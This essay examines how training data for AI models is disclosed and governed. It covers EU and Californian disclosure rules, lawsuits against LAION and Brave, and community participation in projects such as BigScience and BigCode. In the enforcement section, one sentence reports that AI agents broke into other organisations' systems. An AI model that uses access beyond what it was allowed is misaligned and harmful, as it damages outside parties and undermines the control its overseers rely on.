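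In its summary of training data, OpenAI describes kinds of site, such as government resources and "region-specific portals", but doesn't list the domains it crawled. It says collection of the crawled data began around March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, and doesn't explain who gathered the early pages. A beekeeping club could learn from the summary how to block OpenAI's crawler, but not whether the model had trained on the club's page or a filter had removed it.

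The same form can hold far more detail. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for the open model Apertus 1.5, names and links to sources including FineWeb-2, two collections from the chipmaker NVIDIA and a selection of 12 million LAION images. It also states that the toxicity classifier was trained on datasets made by Pleias, a French AI company. Readers can follow these links to find out how the upstream curators filtered their data. But the summary marks "yes" for both crawlers and synthetic data without describing either.

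### Slow compliance

The duty to publish summaries of training content began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it for another year, and at first most large developers ignored it. In December, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summaries for the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January, none from a major provider.

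The approach of enforcement seems to have led developers to publish more summaries of their training data. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had found 39 by early August 2026 (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). None named the specific websites crawled. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page later listed 80 summaries and another 46 models for which the lab could find none.

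The AI Accountability Lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got a C and a D+, and the lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the model's summary describes no individual dataset except Common Crawl. The best grades went to small developers that publish their data, including two A+ grades for a pair of Pleias models. The lab chose the criteria and wants fuller disclosure, so a low grade does not prove that a provider broke the law. But the Commission promises copyright owners "detailed descriptions of both public and private datasets" in its *General FAQ*, and these summaries do not provide them.

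Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests the Commission has publicly described concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring, after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026)). The Dublin lab, citing the news site Euractiv, says the Office is also investigating the summaries. Nobody has reported a fine. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish their summaries.

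In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers have to report their methods but not the choices behind them, such as what they count as safe. The same applies to curation. A developer that writes "we filtered for quality" has reported a method but not its judgement about what counts as quality. Better enforcement would not fix this, because the disclosure form does not require developers to report that judgement.

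### California's law and the federal bills

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers that offer generative AI to the state's public to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. It must also disclose any cleaning or modification and its purpose. This includes quality filtering, which the European form leaves out, but only filtering the developer did itself. A developer that starts from FineWeb, for example, doesn't have to explain what Hugging Face removed.

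The law exempts systems used only for security, for operating aircraft, or for national defence. It sets no penalty of its own, although California could probably enforce it through the state's unfair competition law. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law forces the company to speak and to give away trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

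Developers have disclosed little under this law too. OpenAI's statement gives mostly broad categories. The article *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* reports that a detection tool rated Anthropic's statement as almost certainly machine-written, and that the file's title still contained the word "DRAFT". Neither point shows the statement is inaccurate.

Congress has passed no comparable law. Under the proposed TRAIN Act, copyright owners who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on their work could use a subpoena to find out. This would help owners who already suspect a developer, but the public would still not learn how anyone filtered the data. The bill will lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027 unless it passes first.

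An earlier bill, the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024, would have applied directly to upstream curators. It covered anyone who created or significantly altered a dataset used to build a generative AI system. They would have had to send the Copyright Office a detailed summary of the copyrighted works in the dataset or pay a penalty of at least $5,000. Nearly every web page is copyrighted, so the summary for a large web dataset would have had to cover billions of works. The bill lapsed without a vote.

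### Voluntary documentation

*Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2018 paper by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed that dataset makers write a datasheet like the ones that describe the properties and limits of electronic components. The maker answers questions about who paid for the dataset, what is missing from it, how the people who labelled it were recruited and paid, how it was cleaned, whether the raw data was kept, and who will correct errors. These answers would cover most of what the European summary leaves out. EleutherAI published a datasheet for the Pile, but no law requires one.

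The AI Act encourages datasheets but does not require them. Companies that supply components or services for a high-risk AI system, such as one that sorts job applicants, must agree in writing to give the system's maker the information it needs. An annotation firm might owe this information to a customer, but not to the public. The Act exempts suppliers that release their components under a free and open-source licence, and its preamble suggests that they publish datasheets instead.

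Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index puts pressure on developers by scoring them out of 100 on what they disclose. In the 2025 edition the average score fell from 58 to about 40, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* describes at length how Anthropic's crawler treats robots.txt and password-protected pages, but the company does not specify its data sources. A good score doesn't guarantee legal compliance, since the Dublin lab could not find European summaries for four of IBM's models. The index rates only model developers, so neither Common Crawl nor Surge has a score.

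### The photographer's case against LAION

Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, sued LAION in Hamburg in 2023 after using a public search tool to find his pictures in its data. To build the dataset, LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from a picture agency's website and checked it against its caption. The agency's terms of use prohibited automated downloads.

European copyright law has two exceptions for text and data mining, which means analysing large amounts of material by computer. One covers scientific research by non-commercial organisations, and copyright owners can't opt out of it. The other covers everyone, including companies, unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable form.

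In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim because the research exception covered LAION's copying. The court held that making a dataset can count as research because others can learn from it later, and noted that LAION had published the dataset for free. Commercial developers' use of the data did not change this. LAION would have lost the exception if a company had both decisive influence over it and privileged access to its results, but Kneschke had not proved that. The legality of a nonprofit's copying can therefore depend on its independence from its sponsors.

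The Higher Regional Court upheld the result in December 2025. It found that the general exception protected LAION too, because in 2021 machines could not reliably read a refusal written in ordinary prose. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Both judgments concern only the copy that LAION made to compare a picture with its caption, so they do not settle whether a developer may train an image generator on the picture.

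### The newspapers' case against Brave

On 2 November 2026 the New York Times sued Brave Software, the browser and search company, in a federal court in Manhattan. The publishers of the Chicago Tribune, Orlando Sentinel and New York Daily News filed a similar suit the same day. Brave copies web pages into an index of more than 30 billion pages and charges for access to it. *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that both complaints name Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere as Brave customers. At least Anthropic, Perplexity and xAI are not defendants, according to *Brave Sued by NYT, Daily News, Tribune, Sentinel* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

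The three regional papers accuse Brave of infringing copyright itself, contributing to its customers' infringement, profiting from infringement it could have stopped, bypassing technical protections, and unjustly enriching itself. They cite a blog post in which Brave says Anthropic used the service to train Claude 2. They also complain that Brave has never disclosed its crawler's name, which publishers need in order to block it. Brave answers that it does what every search engine does, according to Novaknown's *New York Times Sues Brave Over Selling Its Articles to AI Companies* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

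The claims would affect other curators differently. Common Crawl names its crawler, so the complaint about the hidden name would not apply, and because it charges nothing, it would be hard to show that it profits from developers' infringement. However, if the court held that copying articles into a shared index is itself infringement, that reasoning could apply to any web archive. The claim about contributing to infringement depends on what Brave's customers did, so the court may first have to decide whether AI training was fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission.

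Other plaintiffs are testing the same approach. *News generative AI deals revealed* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that News Corp has also sued Brave. A judge refused to dismiss Reddit's case against Perplexity, finding it plausible that Perplexity had conspired to get past access controls by using outside scraping firms. That ruling means only that Reddit's account, if true, could amount to a legal wrong.

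### Whether the rules reach upstream

Critics say that these rules bind developers but not upstream curators. They are largely right about disclosure. Hugging Face published a European summary for its language model SmolLM3, but it does not have to publish one for its dataset FineWeb, although far more models may depend on FineWeb.

Disclosure rules for developers also put some pressure on dataset suppliers. The European form requires providers to describe opt-out measures, including those used by third parties that supplied their datasets. A developer that takes this seriously has to ask its suppliers what they did. OpenAI said in its summary that it applies site owners' refusals of its own crawler to public datasets where it can, but it did not mention what the datasets' makers had done.

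Private curators do face some legal liability, so critics who call them legally unaccountable are mostly wrong. LAION, for example, has faced both a lawsuit and a data protection regulator. But copyright and privacy law protect only the owners of works and the people the data identifies. Speakers of a dialect have no claim under these laws against a curator whose classifier discards text in that dialect, and a beekeeper can't sue because a filter deleted useful beekeeping advice. A curator is therefore much more likely to be taken to court for keeping a page than for removing one, which gives a cautious curator a reason to delete anything doubtful.

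### The cost of openness

Curators also complain that publishing their data exposes them to lawsuits that secretive competitors avoid. Kneschke's case supports this complaint, since he could search LAION's dataset but could not have searched a private one. In 2023 several American authors sued EleutherAI, along with Meta, Microsoft and Bloomberg, because the Pile contained Books3. The plaintiffs later dropped EleutherAI from the case, but each side in an American lawsuit usually pays its own lawyers, so being sued can hurt a small nonprofit even if it never loses.

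Yet secrecy has not kept large developers out of court. Most of the recent suits in Tobitt's round-up are against OpenAI, Perplexity or Anthropic, none of which publishes its training data. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. The writers who sued began with Anthropic's known use of the Pile, and the company's own files then revealed much larger collections. Plaintiffs target developers with money, and a court can order a developer to hand over unpublished records.

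Openness can also help a curator's defence. A Hamburg court counted free publication in LAION's favour, and the newspapers hold Brave's undisclosed crawler against it. Still, a list of lawsuits can't show how often secrecy prevented one, because nobody sues over copying they don't know about. Secrecy probably protects obscure companies best, since they have neither famous products nor published data to attract attention. Openness makes suits easier to bring, which matters most to curators who can't afford to defend one.

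### Extending duties to upstream curators

One reason to require disclosure from upstream curators is that they have information no one else has. A developer can name a corpus but may not know why its maker chose a threshold or what the filter removed. Upstream disclosure is also efficient, because one datasheet can serve a hundred developers. The Dublin lab's grades suggest that small organisations can document their data well. Staff from EleutherAI and Common Crawl helped to design Tarkowski's *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (2025), a white paper that calls for data transparency laws and support for the organisations that look after data.

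The main objection to disclosure rules is the burden on curators. If lawmakers copied the AI Act's penalties, a curator with a budget of €500,000 could face a fine of up to €15 million, 30 times its budget. Regulators would be unlikely to impose the maximum, but some volunteers would stop publishing rather than take that risk. A duty that applied only to published datasets would also miss companies that curate privately, and would give other curators a reason to do the same. In the United States, a curator could argue, as xAI has, that the government may not force it to speak.

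Disclosure rules could achieve much of their benefit without imposing any new duty on nonprofits. The Commission can revise its form to require developers to name the filters, word lists, upstream datasets and annotation firms they use. Anyone who wrote a popular word list would then learn that developers used it, without having to file anything. Developers already know most of these names, and those with real trade secrets could still keep their thresholds and proportions private. Annotation firms have paying customers, so lawmakers could reasonably require them to hand over their guidelines with the labels.

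That would still leave widely used corpora whose makers never recorded what they removed. The law could fairly require their curators to provide a short statement of sources, filters, known faults and changes, but only if they offer the data for training and know that commercial developers use it. This would exempt the retired teacher with her list of crude words. Lawmakers could make the duty easier to accept by protecting curators from damages for faults they report and promptly correct. The protection should not cover anyone who knowingly keeps distributing illegal material, and it must still let copyright owners get their work removed.

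## Giving affected people a say

Participation means having some influence on a decision, and it comes in degrees. Suppose a curator plans a filter that would remove most pages on beekeeping. It can inform beekeepers by publishing the plan, though this doesn't by itself let them change it. It can consult them by inviting comments that it is free to ignore. It can also give each beekeeping club a veto over the use of its own pages, or share the decision by giving beekeepers votes on the filter. Sherry Arnstein, an American policy adviser, drew up a similar ranking for city planning in 1969 and warned that informing and consulting people can be token gestures.

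A veto gives real power, but only to take something out. A club that wants its page kept gains nothing from it.

How much influence people should have over training data depends on their relation to it. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the people who create text from those it describes and those who use or are subject to the resulting technology. For a newspaper report of a trial, these might be the journalist, the defendant and someone whose benefits claim is assessed years later by a model trained on the report. The journalist has a claim to control the work and perhaps to be paid for it. The defendant wrote nothing but has a claim to privacy and accuracy. The benefits claimant owns none of the data but has an interest in what the whole corpus covers and what its filters remove. A veto can protect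 the journalist and sometimes the defendant, but the benefits claimant needs a share in decisions about the corpus, or someone to represent them.

### BigScience and its text corpus

BigScience, the 2021–2022 research project, shared decisions unusually widely. It had more than 1,000 participants from 60 countries, and some of them changed its principles. Jernite and colleagues report that participants, especially those with ties to Africa and South-East Asia, warned that others could exploit fully open data. The group's proposed principles include "just rewards", a right to share in the benefits of one's language and data.

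The group also designed a permanent organisation in which data holders, people with rights in the data and its users would make decisions together. BigScience built only part of it. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023) lists agreements with the institutions that held the data, thorough documentation, and access to parts of the corpus for specific purposes. The tool also lets users flag passages that may violate someone's privacy or copyright. According to *BLOOM* (2022), which describes the model trained on the corpus, BigScience could distribute only 223 of the corpus's 498 components because of their licences, the privacy risks and its agreements with the original holders.

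Participants had most influence over the choice of sources. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) reports that the choice of languages depended mainly on which communities took part. BigScience ran events with groups such as Masakhane, a grassroots network of researchers working on African languages, where people listed good sources in their own languages. The resulting catalogue had 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language category. Community-chosen sources supplied 62 percent of the finished text. The rest came from Common Crawl, using filters that native speakers helped to set.

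Even so, other people's choices limited what participants could add. Participants and the catalogue supplied 614 website addresses. BigScience looked for these sites in Common Crawl's archive instead of crawling them itself. The archive had no pages from 48 of the sites and no usable web pages from another 27. After the team removed duplicates, poor text and any site with less than two megabytes left, 147 website datasets remained. A small site nominated by a community could therefore be left out because of the crawler's formula or a size limit.

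### Removal requests for computer code

BigCode, a later project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, let outsiders ask for their data to be removed. Its dataset, The Stack, contains code from GitHub, and *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) calls the series the most influential resource for pretraining code-writing models. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool called "Am I in The Stack", which tells developers whether the dataset includes their repositories (project folders). Owners can then request removal in two clicks. People whose personal details appear in someone else's code can't use this tool, but BigCode gave them an email address to write to.

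Few developers used the veto at first. *SantaCoder* (2023) reports that nine people made requests in the first round, and that BigCode removed 138 of their repositories. By the time BigCode trained its StarCoder model in 2023, 44 people had opted out. For the next model, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the removal of 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations, which held 22,066 files, or about one in 30,000. A scan for malicious software removed more than twice as many files. The low numbers could mean that most developers were content, or that most had never heard of The Stack.

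The veto belongs to the repository's owner, who may not have written the code. In a forum thread called *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a contributor to NixOS, a free operating system, objected to being included but had no power to opt out on the organisation's behalf. If every contributor had a veto, though, one person could withdraw work that hundreds of others wanted to share. An author's opt-out request may also fail to cover copies of the code, since open licences allow anyone to put them in other repositories.

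BigCode planned to release an updated dataset every three months, depending on how many opt-out requests it received. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack*, the third version of the original dataset excluded code whose owners had opted out by 9 February 2023, and the next version applied requests made before 29 July 2026. Someone who opted out in March 2023 therefore waited more than three years for their code to be removed from that dataset. The dataset's terms require users to switch to the newest version, but switching does not change models they have already trained.

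Developers had less influence over what The Stack included by default. The first version was limited to code under permissive licences, which allow almost any reuse. Lozhkov and colleagues later added code with no licence, which its developers had never given the public permission to reuse. They left out code under "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who shares a modified version to do so on the same terms, partly because they were unsure what the copyleft community thought about AI training. Uncertainty about developers' wishes was at least as good a reason to leave out the unlicensed code.

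Hugging Face published a third generation of the dataset in 2026. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an item in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that the company's own code research team made it, not the BigCode collaboration. The veto remains in place despite this change, since Hugging Face still offers the checking tool and promises to apply new removal requests before each update.

### Communities that control their own data

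Other groups collect data themselves, which lets them set conditions before anyone uses it. Tarkowski and Warso describe Te Hiku Media, a Māori nonprofit in New Zealand that gathered donated voice recordings and used them to build language tools for education. It wrote a licence that combines sharing with community control and is named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship. Under the licence, developers have to consider whether a project will benefit the people the recordings came from, as well as whether the speakers agreed.

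Te Hiku is in a stronger position than BigCode's contributors were, because it can refuse access to recordings that nobody else has. But it can't control Māori speech that other people have put online. OpenAI trained Whisper, the speech recogniser it released in 2022, on web audio that included Māori.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, took a more open approach with Common Voice, for which volunteers record and check sentences in their own languages. Tarkowski and Warso report almost 4,000 hours of recordings in Kinyarwanda, Kiswahili and Luganda. Volunteers can choose whether to contribute, and they can help build up a neglected language. But Common Voice traditionally placed the recordings in the public domain, so contributors had no say over later uses. In October 2025 Mozilla moved distribution to its Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where dataset suppliers can set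 their own terms.

Masakhane falls between the two. It is a network of researchers rather than the owner of a single archive, and its members create datasets as well as advising other people's projects. The datasets matter because advice could not make up for missing text. ROOTS contained 0.4 gigabytes of text in the languages it classes as African, compared with 1,322 gigabytes in those of Europe and Asia.

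### Public input on a chatbot's rules

People affected by a model who contributed nothing identifiable to it have had the most say in experiments on post-training. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. The participants broadly resembled the adult population in age, sex, income and region. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people can write short statements and vote on one another's.

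The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a set of principles, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. They then trained one model on each set. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. This is good evidence that public input does not have to make a model less capable.

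The public did not control the outcome, however. Anthropic and its partner chose the participants, wrote the opening statements, removed some submissions and merged others. They also left out statements that divided the main groups of voters, although who decides matters most on those statements. Anthropic later used a principle on disability rights from the experiment for its Claude 3 models, but its own staff wrote most of the much longer constitution it published in January 2026. The experiment was therefore a consultation that had some effect on a commercial product. OpenAI also consulted the public in 2025, surveying more than 1,000 people around the world and changing parts of its published rules for models in response.

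### Proposals for shared control

Tarkowski and Warso propose managing datasets as a commons, a resource that a community looks after under agreed rules. One of their six principles is that a trusted institution should control access, enforce licences, negotiate with AI developers and involve the community in decisions. Their model is Wikipedia, where a foundation runs the servers and volunteers make most of the rules about content. They also want companies that profit from shared data to give something in return.

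The institution could be a data trust, in which trustees manage data for named beneficiaries and have a duty to put those people's interests first. It could also be a cooperative owned by its contributors. Either would have more bargaining power than a lone blogger. But the choice of beneficiaries is crucial, because trustees who must serve contributors might hold out for a high price or restrict access, which could harm people who need a model that works in their language.

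Baack focuses more on the web archive and its filtered versions. He suggests creating formal ways to request changes to the crawl and letting volunteers help decide which parts of the web matter. A beekeeping association, for example, could then ask for neglected sites to be added and get a reasoned answer. The specialist organisations he proposes would filter the archive continuously, because what counts as offensive varies between places and over time. He also wants developers to choose from a wider variety of filtered versions, since relying on a few defaults could increase global inequality.

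### Who takes part

One objection is that the people who take part are unrepresentative, and BigCode's record supports it. Hughes and colleagues report that a third of its 675 participants in May 2023 were in the United States, and the project generally expected applicants to have a professional research background. In early 2023 members also consulted 50 people, mostly researchers, engineers and community managers from North America and Europe. None of those interviewed wanted to opt out. The consultation therefore missed the views of dozens of developers elsewhere who had already done so, for reasons that included a lack of payment and a belief that BigCode should have asked first.

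The usual reply is that volunteers are still more representative than the few employees who would otherwise decide. That is true, but it is a better reason to listen to volunteers than to give them authority. Volunteers can point out that a filter is deleting good Swahili even if they aren't typical, but they need to be typical, or to have a mandate from others, to settle whether a corpus should include frank writing about sex. BigScience's participants were strongest at pointing out errors.

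Tarkowski and Warso warn that without support, helping to run a commons becomes something only people with spare time can easily do. Paying participants would reduce this bias but not remove it.

A related objection is that curators can't reach most of the people affected. For some purposes they don't have to. If a curator draws a panel at random, the margin of error for a yes-or-no question is roughly:

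margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share who say yes and n is the number of people on the panel. With 1,000 people evenly split, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, whether the population is one million or a hundred million. This margin doesn't apply to a self-selected group, even one of 10,000, because the people who stayed away may think differently.

But a random panel can represent small groups poorly. If speakers of a dialect make up 1 percent of the population, a panel of 1,000 will include about ten of them, and the margin of error for their views will be about 31 percentage points. They could also lose every vote. A curator deciding how to treat that dialect should therefore recruit many more of its speakers and ask them separately. Random selection also requires a list of people to draw from, and no such list exists for everyone affected by a worldwide model.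 Anthropic's panel was limited to one country. Listing the people affected is easier for a corpus in Welsh or Māori.

### Speed and capture

Participants can deliberate about rules and categories instead of individual documents. Discussing every document would be too slow, because a corpus can have billions, and even one second for each would take a person decades. For the second version of The Stack, 15 volunteers inspected samples from around 1,000 types of file and rejected 130 of the types, which removed 39 programming languages from the dataset altogether. BigScience gave participants a program that showed how each cleaning step would change a sample, so native speakers could adjust the rules before the team applied them to everything.

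The objection still has some force. BigScience took about a year and depended on the goodwill of hundreds of people. ROOTS came to 1.6 terabytes, while the training set of the newest version of The Stack, built by a company team, is ten times as large. A commercial developer competing with rivals is unlikely to wait a year for each corpus. It could more easily use rules that a standing panel had agreed in advance, and ask the panel to review only new or disputed ones. The long gap between removals from The Stack suggests that deliberation is not always the cause of delay, since those requests could be carried out without debate.

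The most serious objection is that organised groups will capture the process. Companies that sell mite treatments could send 150 employees to an open meeting of 200 people and vote to classify the independent clubs' advice as unreliable. Capture can also happen without bad intentions. Languages entered ROOTS largely because their speakers turned up, which favoured communities that were already organised.

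Random selection is the best protection against packed meetings. If 500 people work for the treatment companies in a country with 50 million adults, a random panel of 1,000 has about a 1 percent chance of including any of them. The companies could still lobby the panel's members or supply most of its evidence. Organisers who use Polis can also require support from each of the main groups of voters instead of a simple majority. This stops one faction from winning by numbers alone, but it also lets each faction block change, which protects whatever rule is already in place.

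Organisers can also capture the process. Jernite and colleagues warn that the people who write the first standards tend to favour values that protect their own interests. BigCode encouraged anyone in the project to join its working groups, but a steering committee led by staff from ServiceNow and Hugging Face decided what the groups could not settle. It is reasonable for organisations that pay for the computing to keep the final say, as long as they disclose it. A curator can limit the risk of capture by publishing who took part, who paid them and which recommendations it rejected, and by stating beforehand which decisions will bind it. Otherwise, participation can give a curator legitimacy it hasn't earned, because people assume that a decision made after consultation was a shared one.

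### Choice and voice

People can also escape a bad curator by using a different one. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and staying to try to change it "voice". Exit is usually quicker than voice and doesn't require people to attend meetings. It also allows people to disagree permanently. One developer can train on a corpus that includes frank writing about sex and another on a corpus that leaves it out, whereas a vote would impose one answer on both.

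Baack's rival filtered versions would increase choice if they really differ. Suppose each version has a 30 percent chance of deleting most text in a certain dialect. If every developer uses the same version, there is a 30 percent chance that all models lose the dialect. If five makers each produce a version and decide independently, the chance that all five versions delete it is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. But if all five makers copy the same word list or quality classifier, the chance goes back to 30 percent. Funders who want variety should therefore pay for different methods and different people, not just more datasets.

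Another limitation of choice is that developers, rather than most of the people affected, choose the corpus. Competition therefore helps users only if developers disclose their sources and users can notice the difference. It does not help people described in the data, because a second corpus that omits their medical details leaves those details in the first. They need a right to have their details removed, regardless of what a majority or the market prefers.

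When everyone depends on the same decision, giving people a say in it works better than offering them a choice of datasets. Common Crawl's selection of sites is such a decision as long as most rival versions start from its archive, and so are the decisions of a foundation that holds the only large corpus in a small language. A choice of datasets is the better remedy when they are cheap to copy and people want different things, such as stricter or looser filters for offensive jokes.

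The two remedies also strengthen each other. A curator has more reason to listen to people who can leave. Te Hiku, for example, can negotiate over its recordings because it can withhold them. The beekeepers have no such power over a web archive, since losing one club's pages would make no difference to it. A national association that could withdraw a thousand clubs' pages, or help a rival curator collect them, would be harder to ignore.
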